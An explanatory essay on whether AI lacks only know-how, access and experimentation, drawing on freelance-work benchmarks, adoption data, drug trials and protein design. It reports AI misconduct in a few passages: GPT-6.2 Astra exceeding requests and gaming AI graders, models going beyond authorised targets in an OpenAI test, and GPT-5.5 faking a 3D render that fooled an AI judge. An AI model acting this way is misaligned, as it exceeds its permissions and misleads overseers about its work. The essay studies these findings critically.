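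The measure is inexpensive and precise, and it has no maximum score that models will soon reach. But it cannot separate know-how from reasoning, because a fall in perplexity could come from improvement in either or both. A model predicting the next line of OpenAI's code has to work out what the program is meant to do, and it also benefits from knowing how OpenAI's programmers name things. An equally clever model that had never seen code from the company would do worse.

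Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also thinks perplexity is easy to game and that a limit based on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

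The last objection is that OpenAI's figures describe base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to solve problems and use tools. A laboratory that reached the limit could leave its base model unchanged and spend more on this later training, which might produce a far more capable agent with the same official perplexity. If a large part of a model's ability comes from later training, the perplexity of its base model is a poor way to decide whether models are intelligent enough.

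### Buying know-how

Wang's practical reply is that an employer with a model that does the job well will not care whether its developers gave it know-how or intelligence. If the developers can buy the know-how, a model that learns slowly may still become very good.

AI labs are already buying domain know-how on a large scale. Patel describes job listings for lawyers to write realistic securities filings, consultants to prepare market research templates, and specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files. He estimates that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, who complete example tasks, explain their reasoning and write the rules for marking answers.

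Reinforcement learning can work even when experts cannot explain what they know. The claims handler learned from files and their outcomes, and a model can do the same. It guesses which claims are false and the training program rewards correct guesses, so nobody has to describe the pattern. The model may need far more files than she did, but a large insurer has millions.

Inefficiency also matters less when developers pay for it only once. Dwarkesh Podcast's *the next paradigm* presents the optimists' view that the cost of training is spread over billions of sessions, so the model's ability to learn within each session is what counts. Suppose teaching a model an occupation costs $50 million, while training one person costs $20,000. The model is cheaper once it does the work of more than 2,500 people. In an occupation with a million workers, it would cost $50 per worker. The cost can be spread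 this way because every copy of the model has the skill from the start, whereas each person must be trained separately.

Buying practice tasks works best for skills that many employers share. An insurer's own know-how, such as how its managers treat a long-standing customer with a doubtful claim, is worth paying for only if you are that insurer, and it may change when a manager leaves. A small firm may have a few hundred relevant cases, which is enough for a good employee to learn from but far too few for current training methods. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that laboratories would not need to buy practice tasks if models were close to learning as people do.

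Wang expects AI to greatly surpass people in every field, which would take more than shared skills. Examples bought from experts can bring a model up to their level, and automatically scored practice can take it further. But in the newest parts of a science, or in an industry that does not exist yet, nobody has the know-how to write such examples. A model would have to gain that know-how from limited experience, as the first human experts will.

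## What is "plumbing", and how much does it hold AI back?

Wang's second gap, plumbing, covers obstacles such as a missing password. Even an accountant with twenty years of know-how cannot close a company's books on her first morning without one.

Closing the monthly accounts is an ordinary example. In the first week of December, a finance employee at a 200-person company has to work out what it earned and spent in November. She matches bank payments to the ledger, chases missing invoices, estimates what the company owes suppliers for work they have done but not yet billed, and explains any figure that looks odd.

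A model doing this job would have to read the ledger, the bank account, the payroll and the expense claims, which may be in four programs that do not exchange data. It would need permission to change the ledger, and perhaps to email suppliers. It would have to know about earlier decisions, for example that the finance director agreed in March to spread the cost of a software licence over three years. It would also need a way to check its work. Comparing the ledger with the bank balance catches some mistakes, but not a repair bill booked as rent, because the totals still match. Somebody also has to answer for the result. If the accounts are wrong and the company breaks the terms of a loan, the bank will expect the finance director to explain.

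Passwords and software links are clearly plumbing. Knowing about the decision in March is closer to know-how, and noticing the misplaced repair bill takes judgement. So when AI fails at office work, we need to look at how it failed before blaming the plumbing.

### The Remote Labor Index

Wang helped create a test that makes this possible. While he ran Scale AI, he was a senior author of the Remote Labor Index, which Scale built with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, to measure how often AI agents can complete paid freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 240 projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work.

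The projects in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* include redesigning an engagement ring in 3D with a different stone, and turning a recorded voiceover into a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

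Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, gives the latest scores, which Anthropic published when it released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

| Date | Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
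| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of the 240 projects. Those were mostly small jobs, worth $1,720 of the nearly $144,000 total. Thirteen months later the best agent completed about 99. Hinchcliffe puts the doubling time at roughly three months but doubts that anyone can safely project it forward, because the score can't exceed 100%, a limit it would reach within two more doublings.

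### Why the agents failed

In 2025 the evaluators found poor quality in about 46% of the agents' work and missing parts in 36%. About 18% had corrupt or unusable files, and in 15% the files contradicted each other, for example when a house looked different from one view to the next. Some work had more than one of these faults.

A corrupt file sounds like a plumbing problem, and so does a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the agents had a budget of $30 per project and made videos with Google's Veo 3, which produces clips about eight seconds long. These limits probably explain part of the video's failure, but a competent freelancer would have noticed that it was too short and told the client or found another method.

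The designers had also removed most of the plumbing. They gave every agent the full brief and all the files, and left out projects that required talking to the client or working in a team. No agent failed because it lacked a password or didn't know about an earlier decision. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to weak cognitive skills. In particular, agents could not check and correct their own work, especially when this meant looking closely at a building or playing through a game. The low scores of 2025 are therefore poor evidence that models were already intelligent enough and lacked only access.

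Better tools did help later. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a computer with more than 30 professional programs, the ability to click and type in them, and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent to criticise the work, because the first usually rated its own work too highly. These changes make it hard to compare July's scores with those from 2025.

Models are easier to compare within the July tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 worked in the same scaffold with the same programs, and Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects. Its budget was $150 instead of $50, mainly because it costs more per token. The model itself probably accounts for most of the difference, much as it did in the cyber tests.

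The July results also show that the remaining weaknesses are uneven. Agents did no worse on projects that took people longer, so a time horizon would be almost meaningless here. They finished some programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but still could not transcribe music or try out a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. Transcribing music requires hearing notes accurately, which is neither plumbing nor the kind of reasoning used to prove theorems.

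### An exam and a job

Scale and the Center for AI Safety also released Humanity's Last Exam in 2025, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed. One question asks for a translation of a Roman-era inscription in Palmyrene script, and another is about the tendons of hummingbirds. The organisers kept only questions that leading models had got wrong, so scores started near zero by design.

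In 2025, GPT-5 answered about a quarter of the exam questions but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 57.2% on the exam with tools, and 20.8% on the projects. No single person could come close to 57% on the exam, because nobody is an expert in ancient inscriptions, bird anatomy and advanced mathematics at once. But one professional has done each of the freelance projects, for a few hundred dollars.

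This gap supports Wang less than it seems to, even though a model that outdoes any scholar on an exam still fails at four out of five freelance jobs. The model doesn't lack access, because the projects come with everything a freelancer would receive. Many of its failures involve seeing, checking and finishing, so the gap is mostly between some mental abilities and others. Freelance work also leaves more room for error, since an exam question has one short answer and a floor plan can be wrong in many places.

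The gap is also closing. GPT-5's exam score was about 15 times its project score, while GPT-6 Astra's is less than three times. The models and the software around them improved in that year, but the projects did not become better connected to anything.

AI models score higher on other tests of paid work when the instructions are clearer. *New AI Economics Brief Issue 1* contrasts the 2.5% score on the Remote Labor Index with Claude Opus 4.1's 47% on OpenAI's GDPval, which came close to matching professionals on well-specified tasks. Real office work is usually messier than either test. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that even high scores on such benchmarks would not mean AI could automate whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained. A model that completed all 240 Remote Labor Index projects might still be unable to close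 the accounts if nobody told it about the software licence.

### A smarter model that is harder to use

Many people complain that GPT-6.2 Astra gained intelligence but lost usefulness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. It also tends to do more than the user asked, and is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. He reports that most feedback has been negative, although some people like the model. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI has more to do to make its models "nice to work with", but called their intelligence extraordinary.

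Mowshowitz adds that people now feel "they mostly have enough artificial intelligence" and would like some artificial wisdom. The first point is close to Wang's claim, but wisdom in this sense doesn't fit his list, because it is neither plumbing nor know-how about a particular field. If a manager asks for a short summary of the accounts before a meeting with the bank, a good assistant realises that the loan terms matter most. A model with access to every relevant file might still send twelve pages on office supplies. Most people would call that a failure of understanding, and many would count understanding as part of intelligence.

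One critic's impressions and a selection of users' comments are weak evidence of how useful a model is on average. But Epoch AI's trial of models on its own office work supports the same conclusion. Hong notes that even the two models that lead Epoch's index of general ability fell short.

### People who already have access

An employee can supply much of the missing plumbing herself. She has the passwords, knows about earlier decisions and can ask a colleague. If plumbing were the main obstacle, AI should therefore be very useful to people like her.

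METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly assigned 246 of their tasks to be done with or without AI allowed. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. It made them 19% slower, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. They spent time writing instructions, waiting, and correcting code that did not fit the project's unwritten habits. The models had access to the files, but they lacked context the programmers had built up over years and often produced work that was not good enough.

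That result is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and published its findings in February 2026. Programmers from the first study took about 18% less time with AI, though the plausible range was from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many programmers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. If programmers withhold the tasks on which AI would save them the most time, the experiment measures only the tasks on which it helps less.

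Both experiments are older than the models Wang has in mind, and the size of the change between them is uncertain. Still, the same programmers probably went from losing time to saving it within about a year. They had full access to their projects throughout, so the improvement more likely came from better models and tools, and perhaps more practice in using them, than from new permissions.

### How far firms have adopted AI

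Individuals have taken up AI quickly. Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Companies find it harder to hand over whole processes. In a November 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of its business, but only 23% said it was expanding the use of agents anywhere in the business. The second figure may well be much higher now, but the gap is what we would expect if plumbing matters, because an employee can open a chatbot without asking anyone, whereas an agent that changes the ledger needs the finance department's approval.

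The job market also provides newer evidence. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) measures how exposed American companies are to AI agents by comparing their share prices with the weekly use of agents, then examines 34.8 million job postings. In companies one standard deviation more exposed, growth in postings was 2.11% lower over the next six months and 3.20% lower over nine. The difference was concentrated in less senior jobs. Use of AI in general had no significant effect once Tsyvinski accounted for agents.

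This supports Wang in one respect, because employers seem to respond more to AI that can act on a task than to AI that only answers questions. However, share prices partly reflect investors' expectations, and a manager may stop hiring long before agents take over the work, because she expects that they will. The effect is also small for a technology that is supposedly close to surpassing people in every field.

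The market on Upwork, the source of most of the Remote Labor Index's projects, has also changed modestly. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA studied more than two million contracts there from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand for the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Freelancers' education, experience and ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, and their hourly rates became more useful. The best agents could complete no more than a few per cent of the projects in the index for nearly all of that period. AI can therefore affect a market without finishing whole jobs, perhaps because clients use it to do the easier parts themselves.

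Some demand has moved to AI-related projects. Research by OpenAI and Upwork, described in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, found that these projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. For example, a company that wants an agent to handle its invoices may pay a freelancer to do the plumbing that connects the agent to its systems.

### Decades or a few years?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, accept that putting AI to use takes longer than inventing it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they conclude that the economic and social changes will take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything, but gradually and under human control.

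"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes four stages: inventing better AI methods, building useful products, people and companies choosing to use them, and reorganising work around them. Each stage has its own speed limit. A laboratory can release a better model in a few months, but a hospital has to test a product on its own patients, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress in such high-stakes work, because errors can do serious harm and regulators want evidence.

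Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, left the rest of the factory unchanged and gained little. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the production line and changed how they trained workers, which took about 40 years. A company that adds a model to its existing monthly routine may be making the same mistake. If three managers still have to approve each payment and one is on holiday, the accounts will be late however quickly the model works.

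Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that adoption figures can be misleading. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by the second half of 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A newer adoption figure of 53% of the population could include many people who use a chatbot only once a week, for tasks such as planning dinner.

Wang therefore agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that greater intelligence would not by itself transform the economy, but they disagree about how long the other necessary changes will take. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose very quickly, from 2.5% to 41.3%, but this cannot settle the disagreement. The index measures what agents can do in a test, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with what organisations do afterwards. So far, the Upwork and hiring figures better support their view that change will be gradual, though most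 of the data comes from before the largest gains.

Past hiring may also be a poor guide to the future. *New AI Economics Brief Issue 1* describes a theory by Philip Trammell of Stanford that automation may come later than expected but then go faster. This could happen with the monthly accounts. If agents can do 19 of the 20 steps, the company may keep the same employee, because it still needs someone who understands the accounts well enough to do the last one. Once agents can do that step too, much of the job could disappear within months.

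This is compatible with steady progress on separate tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings that experienced workers gave AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps. A finance office might therefore notice only slight improvement each month until the model no longer needs help.

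### Can agents build the plumbing themselves?

The comparison with electricity has a weakness. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent may be able to write the software that connects it to a company's ledger. If agents can do this for every company, Wang's second gap might close in a few years.

This reply is convincing for the technical links. Writing a program that copies bank payments into a ledger is ordinary coding, and agents are very good at it. They may not need such a program, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that can use existing software as an employee does, filling in online forms and updating customer records. One connection to a popular accounting program would also work for thousands of companies, so the cost per company could be tiny. An agent with access to old emails could also find out about the decision in March.

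Permission is different, because an agent can ask the finance director for access to the bank account but cannot properly grant itself that access, and she has reasons to hesitate. OpenAI tested whether models go beyond what they are allowed to do when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement if it carries over to real offices. Mowshowitz also quotes a test of professional work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for alignment and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%. Astra scored higher partly because it asks before acting and does not leak personal data. Mowshowitz still considers the model "pretty misaligned". A director who reads both opinions might reasonably let the agent prepare payments but keep the right to send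 them.

A more intelligent agent makes fewer mistakes, but it could also do more damage with the same password, and the director would find it harder to follow what it had done.

Checking work is also hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on older models' results. When it judged newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to show its 3D model of a bathroom, but it faked the picture with an image generator. Anyone who opened the 3D model would have seen that it was malformed, but an AI judge that cannot use the software well would have missed this.

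Suppose a company makes 2,000 ledger entries a month and each takes a person three minutes, for a total of 100 hours. If an agent makes the entries but a person spends a minute checking each one, the work takes 33 hours. If the agent could reliably flag the 100 doubtful entries and get the rest right, checking would take less than two hours. This further saving depends on the agent's ability to identify where it might be wrong, which is as much a matter of intelligence as of plumbing.

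Someone must still be responsible for the accounts. Existing companies may take years to agree on how far a director can rely on work she has not checked. But a new accounting firm, with no existing office to reorganize, could build its business around agents, insure itself against their mistakes and accept responsibility for the accounts by contract. If such firms were much cheaper, competition could bring change faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The firms' growth would depend on how quickly clients trusted them with bank accounts and how much insurers charged to cover errors. Insurers would probably want to see a few years of claims before offering a low price.

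## How far does experimentation slow AI outside mathematics?

Wang says the third thing AI still lacks is experimentation. An insurer that waits for a few years of claims before lowering its price is running a sort of experiment. Nobody can work out in advance how often an AI agent's mistakes will cost a client money, because most of those mistakes have not happened yet.

The need for experiments rarely slows mathematicians, since a proof needs no new facts from the outside world. In other fields, progress often depends on facts that nobody has recorded. For example, if no patient has ever taken a new drug together with a common blood-pressure pill, no database contains the result, so even a more intelligent AI could not look it up.

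Some systems are too complex to predict by calculation, even when people know the rules. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only about 3.3 days, and measuring them a thousand times more accurately extends it by about ten. Living cells are even harder to predict, because biologists do not know all the rules.

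Many experiments also take as long as the process being studied. Cells that divide once a day need 20 days to grow from one cell to about a million. A school that tries a new way of teaching reading has to wait to see whether the children learn to read.

### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei made an earlier and fuller version of Wang's point in October 2024. *Machines of Loving Grace* borrows the economic idea of marginal return, which is the extra output from one more unit of an input while the others stay the same. For example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, so if it has 100 of each, another pilot adds nothing. Amodei proposes thinking about intelligence the same way, by estimating for each task how much being smarter would help, and how soon.

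Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs in millions of copies. It can use a computer as an employee does, order materials and direct a laboratory. This AI already has most of the know-how and plumbing that Wang considers missing, so the obstacles he describes would remain even after developers had closed those gaps.

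Experiments can run only as fast as the outside world allows, and scientists often need the result of one before they can plan the next. Data may also be lacking, as in particle physics, where researchers have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and people's refusal to be harmed impose further constraints. Finally, physics sets limits, such as the minimum energy a computer needs to erase a bit of information.

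Wang's single term "experimentation" covers slow experiments, missing data and unpredictability. Physical laws don't clearly fit anywhere on his list, and neither do the rules and habits that Teslo blames for slow progress in medicine.

Amodei thinks these limits hold intelligence back severely at first, but that over time it "increasingly routes around" them. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, build a larger particle accelerator sooner, or design clinical trials that need less paperwork. He guesses that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments would fail and scientists would have to wait for the next attempt.

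His main argument is that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck, and many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. He mentions CRISPR, a bacterial defence system known since the 1980s. Scientists took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

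The example is weaker than it looks, because much of the delay came from not knowing what the system did. Researchers noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but no one showed that they protect bacteria from viruses until an experiment on yogurt bacteria, published in 2007. Even clever people could not have edited genes with the system before someone had found this out. A scientist's repeated success may also reflect a well-equipped laboratory as much as talent. Amodei calls his figures guesses, and the tenfold speed-up is best read as one.

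Amodei writes in a footnote that he expects self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, to have a smaller effect than people might imagine, because extra intelligence helps less and less once other things are scarce. Wang says that other things are already scarce, but he still fears self-improvement most.

### Physics without a laboratory

Theoretical physics is probably the science closest to mathematics, and AI now does its calculations about as well as anyone. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, with answers that are easy to check and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write its own programs, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of $2.33. The researchers at first marked several more answers wrong, then found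 that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

Without web search, the model still solved 46, which suggests it had memorised much of the literature. AI seems to have a great deal of the know-how that physicists write down.

A day of expert calculation now costs a few dollars, but calculation comes late in a physicist's work. The test left out the earlier steps of building a theory, asking a good question about it, and turning that question into something a person or a program can calculate. Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which known methods extend a known result, and note that agents working alone have not yet made a notable breakthrough in the field. In their experience, agents are poor at switching to a simpler, equally interesting problem when the first one proves too hard. When asked for new problems, agents also dwell on details that a physicist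 may find dull. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot quantify these impressions and that colleagues may have had different experiences.

More experiments would not obviously fix either weakness. Taste in problems looks like unwritten know-how, and knowing when to change course looks much like intelligence, so the physics results only partly fit Wang's claim. Experiments become the limit later, when physicists have to choose between theories. If a model produced a thousand consistent theories of dark matter in a week, astronomers would still have only the same telescopes to test them with.

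### Proteins that stick

Biologists need experiments much earlier. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. Some medicines are proteins that stick to a particular target in the body. Designing such a medicine means finding a shape that fits the target and then a chain that will fold into that shape.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November, describes laboratory tests of proteins designed with GPT-6.2. Researchers gave the model the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and marked where a new protein should attach. The model wrote programs that designed small proteins to fit. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that a specialist model, SolubleMPNN, then chose the amino acids, and two more specialist models filtered the candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested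 322 of the proteins, and 35 of them (about 11%) bound to their targets.

OpenAI also had GPT-6.2 write new amino-acid sequences for existing proteins, including parts of antibodies, the proteins with which the immune system recognises invaders.

| Task | Target | Proteins tested | Proteins that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design a new small protein | Five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| Rewrite the sequence of a small protein | MDM2 | 88 | 75 (85%) |
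| Rewrite the sequence of a small protein | VEGF-A | 42 | 26 (62%) |
| Rewrite the sequence of a small protein | PD-1 | 59 | 8 (14%) |
| Rewrite parts of an antibody | IL-4Rα | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Rewrite parts of an antibody | PD-1 or PD-L1 | 272 | 179 (66%) |

Rewriting succeeded more often than creating new designs, mostly because the model started from a structure that already worked. Success among the new designs also varied widely by target. Of the 35 that bound, 18 were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA.

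Eleven per cent is high by older standards. *Latent-X* (2025), a paper about a specialist design model, puts the success rate of screening millions of random compounds below 1%. But *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, another specialist model, reported 19%. These comparisons are rough because some targets are much easier than others. Still, specialist models had already shortened the design stage, and the main novelty is that a general-purpose model can now do part of their work.

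A higher success rate saves more money than time. If each protein design has an 11% chance of binding, testing 20 gives a 90% chance of at least one success. At a 1% chance of binding, the same odds would require about 230 designs. But a laboratory with the right equipment can make and test 230 proteins at once, so needing only 20 may save hardly any time.

Binding is also only the first thing a laboratory has to establish. 羅 (2026), in *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*, lists open questions about the designs, including whether they bind only to the intended target, are stable, and have any useful biological effect. Some cancer cells use PD-L1, one of the five targets, to evade the immune system. A protein that binds to PD-L1 might also stick to healthy tissue, fall apart in the blood, or bind at a spot where it does nothing to help immune cells. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no figures for how tightly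 the proteins bind, how potent they are, or whether they are toxic. OpenAI plans to test next whether its designs have an effect after binding, such as killing cancer cells.

### A drug for scarred lungs

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs until patients struggle to breathe. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drugs, said in 2021 that it had gone from choosing a biological target to naming a candidate drug in less than 18 months. AI helped with both steps.

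The drug then had to be tested in people. Companies first test a drug's safety on a few people (Phase 1), then look for a suitable dose and signs of benefit (Phase 2), and finally compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in many patients (Phase 3). Rentosertib has now reached Phase 3, which often takes several years, so 2030 is a reasonable guess for its approval if things go well.

If that guess is right, approval will come about nine years after Insilico named the candidate. AI is much better now than it was in 2021, but even if it had found the drug in an afternoon, patients would get it only about a year and a half sooner. To shorten the remaining nine years, AI would have to change the trials or find a drug that is easier to test.

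Trials need many patients because people differ. If *σ* measures how much patients' results vary and *δ* is the average difference the drug makes, a trial needs roughly

16 × (*σ*/*δ*)²

patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A drug whose effect is half as large as the usual variation needs about 64 patients per group. If the effect is only a tenth as large as the variation, it needs 1,600.

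An earlier trial of rentosertib, which Insilico published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. The 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of about 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on a placebo lost about 20. That is encouraging, but a few unusual patients could account for much of the difference between groups this small. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that people live with for years.

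The formula supports Amodei's explanation for slow trials. He blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work, because small benefits take large studies to measure and leave regulators with difficult choices. If AI found drugs with effects twice as large, trials would need a quarter as many patients. Regulators also move faster when a treatment clearly works. They approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID within nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

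The vaccines are a favourable case, though, because infections were spreading so fast that researchers soon had enough cases to compare the vaccinated group with the control group. A company can recruit 1,600 patients at 100 hospitals at once, but to test whether a drug slows scarring over a year, patients still have to take it for a year.

As in Teslo's examples, the wait delays AI's effect on medicine but doesn't prevent AI from becoming better than human drug developers, who face the same wait. The wait is much less reassuring about weapons, which Wang also mentions, because anyone making a biological weapon would still need laboratory work but would be very unlikely to apply for approval.

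### Can AI find ways round the wait?

AI can replace some experiments with simulations, which works well where scientists know the equations. For example, a problem in *TheoPhysEval* concerns the disturbances that form as a fluid flows over a flat plate, and an agent can solve it by calculating the flow instead of building a water tunnel.

Simulation is much less reliable for proteins. The specialist models had screened OpenAI's 322 designs on a computer, but 287 still failed to show binding in the laboratory. In an earlier project with the company Retro Biosciences, OpenAI warned that computer-only tests of protein models often have limited value, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein. That warning also applies to its newest results on MotifBench, a computer test of protein design. OpenAI's latest internal model met the requirements with 43.7% of its designs, compared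 with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but 凤凰网 cautions that no laboratory has yet confirmed the advantage.

Simulations should improve, but scientists first have to collect more measurements. Predicting the shape of a protein from its amino acids is now fairly reliable because biologists spent decades working out the shapes of real proteins. Nobody has comparable data on what thousands of new drugs do in the human body over ten years.

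**Automated laboratories** have produced better evidence that AI can speed up experiments. A model proposes a set of trials, robots mix the ingredients, instruments measure the results, and the model uses those results to choose the next set. This work is recent. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 made a method of copying DNA 79 times as efficient. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) covered that result last December and explained that AI had advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on laboratory work.

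Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) described a laboratory the company had set up with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology firm. The system cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. OpenAI argues that "the bottleneck is iteration" in much of life science, and that automated laboratories can remove it. This bottleneck is close to Wang's third gap.

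OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) concerns the Chan-Lam coupling, a reaction that joins two molecules and is useful for making drugs. OpenAI connected GPT-5.4 to Maria, a chemistry system with its own high-speed laboratory, built by the company Molecule.one. The model suggested adding a mild oxidant called TEMPO. AI Brief's *OpenAI says GPT-5.4 helped improve a medicinal chemistry reaction* (2026) reports that, in two rounds of experiments, yields rose for 88% of the molecules tested on one side of the reaction and 83% on the other, and the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2% of the theoretical maximum.

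A model that is already out of date increased the amount of product by half in only two rounds. That is still modest compared with solving the Riemann hypothesis, since the reaction loses three-quarters of the possible product on average. The reaction is also unusually easy to automate, because it fits in a tiny well on a plate and an instrument can measure how much product it made. Research on patients or schools can rarely be automated this easily.

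Automated laboratories could also improve the models, because each trial gives developers a result to train on. OpenAI's main protein test produced 322 results, only 35 of them successes, whereas a proof checker can check that many attempted proofs almost immediately. If a model's skill in biology grows with the number of results it trains on, robots that run experiments day and night may matter more for Wang's forecast than a somewhat smarter model.

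Running many trials at once helps most when they do not depend on each other. The chipmaker NVIDIA tested designs from its protein model against 127 targets at once. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* lists successful binding for 115 of them, about 91%. It also lists unintended binding for every target, so each success needs further checks.

Choosing better experiments can also save time. Suppose a chemist wants the right amount of an additive, there are 1,000 possible amounts, and each trial shows whether the amount was too high or too low. Trying them in order could take up to 1,000 rounds. Starting in the middle and halving the range each time takes about ten. If she can run 31 trials at once, spaced evenly across the remaining range, she needs only two rounds. This works because each result rules out a large share of the remaining amounts. But a mixture of 20 ingredients that affect each other,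 with three possible amounts of each, has about 3.5 billion combinations, and a disappointing result may rule out very few of them. A model that has read the whole chemical literature has an advantage here because it can skip combinations that are unlikely to work.

This is the best support for Amodei's view that intelligence finds ways around other limits. It also means that Wang's third gap is no more separate from intelligence than know-how was. Only the time each round of experiments takes is separate, and that varies widely between fields. A chemical reaction may take a night and a cancer trial several years. In AI research, most experiments are computer runs.

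Ageing is probably the hardest case. Amodei thinks that drugs against it will need a reliable biological marker, such as something in the blood, that shows within months whether a treatment is slowing ageing. Researchers could then test many drugs in the time a single trial now takes. But to confirm that a marker predicts how long people live, they have to compare it with how long people lived. They can get some of that evidence without a new wait by using old blood samples from donors whose later health was recorded. These samples cannot show whether a drug that improves the marker also lengthens life, because none of the donors took the drug.

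## Is AI research easier to automate than the Riemann hypothesis was to prove?

AI researchers seldom have to wait years for a result. They can test a new training idea on a small model overnight and see whether it seems to help. This makes AI research a much better candidate for automation than medicine, and Wang's warning depends on it more than on any other field. He considers it far less demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis and, as Lichtenberg quotes him, thinks models will be "intelligent enough to automate all of AI research".

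Wang may well be right that AI research takes easier thinking than proving the Riemann hypothesis did, but it could still be harder to automate because ideas are more expensive to test. Lean could check any attempted proof for next to nothing, while the only sure way to find out whether an idea improves the largest models is to train one, which costs many millions of dollars.

### From an idea to a better model

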